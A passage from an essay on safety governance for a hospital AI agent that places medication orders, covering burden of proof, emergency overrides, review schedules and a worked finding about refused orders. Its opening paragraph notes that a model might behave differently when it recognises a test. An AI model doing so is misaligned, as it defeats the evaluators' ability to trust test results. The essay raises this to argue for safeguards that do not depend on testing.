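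Some constraints can't be adequately tested. For example, a developer can't establish by testing that a model will never try to reach the internet, because the model might behave differently when it recognises a test. The developer should therefore also commit to a specific safeguard, in this case a training environment with no internet connection. The regulators who assessed the EPR nuclear reactor similarly wanted a backup without computers, because they weren't willing to depend on proof that the computers would never fail together.

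### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever wants to depart from a finding. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that the cold might stop the seals from working. They had limited data, and managers at NASA and their own company pressed them. One executive later testified that they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe. They couldn't, so the company approved it. If the managers had had to prove the seals would work at that temperature, the same shortage of data would have stopped the launch.

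This rule can also keep a bad finding in place. For example, the rejection alerts might interrupt clinicians so often that they start missing real emergencies. An engineer who wants to remove the alerts shouldn't need overwhelming evidence to overturn a result based on twelve trials. By the earlier arithmetic, 29 rejections in a row without a lost order would be good evidence that fewer than one in ten still goes wrong. It would be reasonable to require a trial of that size before replacing the alerts with something else. To support a claim of fewer than one in a hundred, the hospital would need about 300 rejections in a row without a lost order.

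Emergencies need a separate rule. American nuclear operators may depart from their licence, with a senior operator's approval, when they must act immediately to protect the public and see no permitted action that would work as well. The hospital could let a senior doctor override the agent's restrictions for one patient, with a review the next day. If reviewers see the same override every week, the restriction probably needs to change.

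### When to look again

Every finding should have a review date, to catch slow changes such as clinicians becoming less attentive, and a condition that reopens it, to catch sudden ones. Frequent review of every finding is impractical, since spending half an hour on each of 200 findings every three months would take 400 hours a year. It is better to review most findings at the next gate and reserve fixed dates for the few that could involve a death.

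If nobody does the review, the finding should stay in force. Otherwise, a busy team could remove a restriction by forgetting to review it. An acceptance of residual risk should instead lapse on its end date, because permission to expose patients to danger shouldn't continue by default.

A reopening condition has to be something people can notice, so "if circumstances change" is too vague to be useful. OpenAI's framework gives better examples of when to reassess a released model's risk, such as after further training that changes its abilities, new connections to other systems that materially increase the risk, or a serious incident. The condition should apply to closed findings too, and anyone should be able to ask to reopen one. Closing a finding should require two people, the owner and someone who doesn't gain from the closure.

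### One finding, two design changes

The red team reported that the lost-rejection finding applied to "any design in which clinicians reject drafts". That describes the trial accurately, but the danger comes from refusing an order without replacing it, so the hospital's log entry is broader.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | When someone or something refuses an order, nobody checks whether the patient still needs a medicine |
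| Evidence | 3 of 12 rejections with a pharmacist playing the agent; 4 of 12 with model A |
| Constraint | Every patient who urgently needs a medicine must have an active order within the set time |
| Present means | A choice between "change the order" and "no medicine needed", and an alert if no changed order follows |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist |
| To change the means | At least 29 refusals in a trial without a lost order, and the medical director's agreement |
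| Review | At every gate, and at least once a year |
| Reopen if | A person or program gains the power to refuse an order, or a patient waits too long after a refusal |

Suppose the hospital can't find enough clinicians to approve drafts and adopts the advice-only design. Clinicians now write every order, and the agent only comments. If a clinician ignores a comment, the order still goes to the pharmacy. The chief pharmacist checks that the agent can't hold up an order and that pharmacists with a query still phone the doctor. The finding no longer applies, so the chief pharmacist and the medical director close it. The entry stays in the log with its reopening condition, in case the hospital later gives the agent more authority.

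Suppose the hospital instead keeps the approval design, passes its last gate, and lets the agent place orders itself for a fixed list of drugs. An engineer closes the finding because clinicians no longer reject draft orders for those drugs, which is correct under the red team's original wording. But the design now includes the maximum-dose check that the hospital added after model A misread micrograms as milligrams. When that check blocks an impossible dose of an antibiotic, the agent moves on to the next patient, and nobody orders the right dose.

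If the check blocked one urgent order a day and a quarter of those went without a replacement, as in the first trial, about 90 patients a year would wait for a medicine they urgently needed. The two-button screen can't help them because no clinician sees it. The broader entry requires the finding to stay open, because the check is a program that can refuse an order. The hospital can then keep the constraint but meet it differently, by alerting the duty pharmacist whenever the check blocks an order and testing the alert on at least 29 blocked orders before the agent places any real ones.
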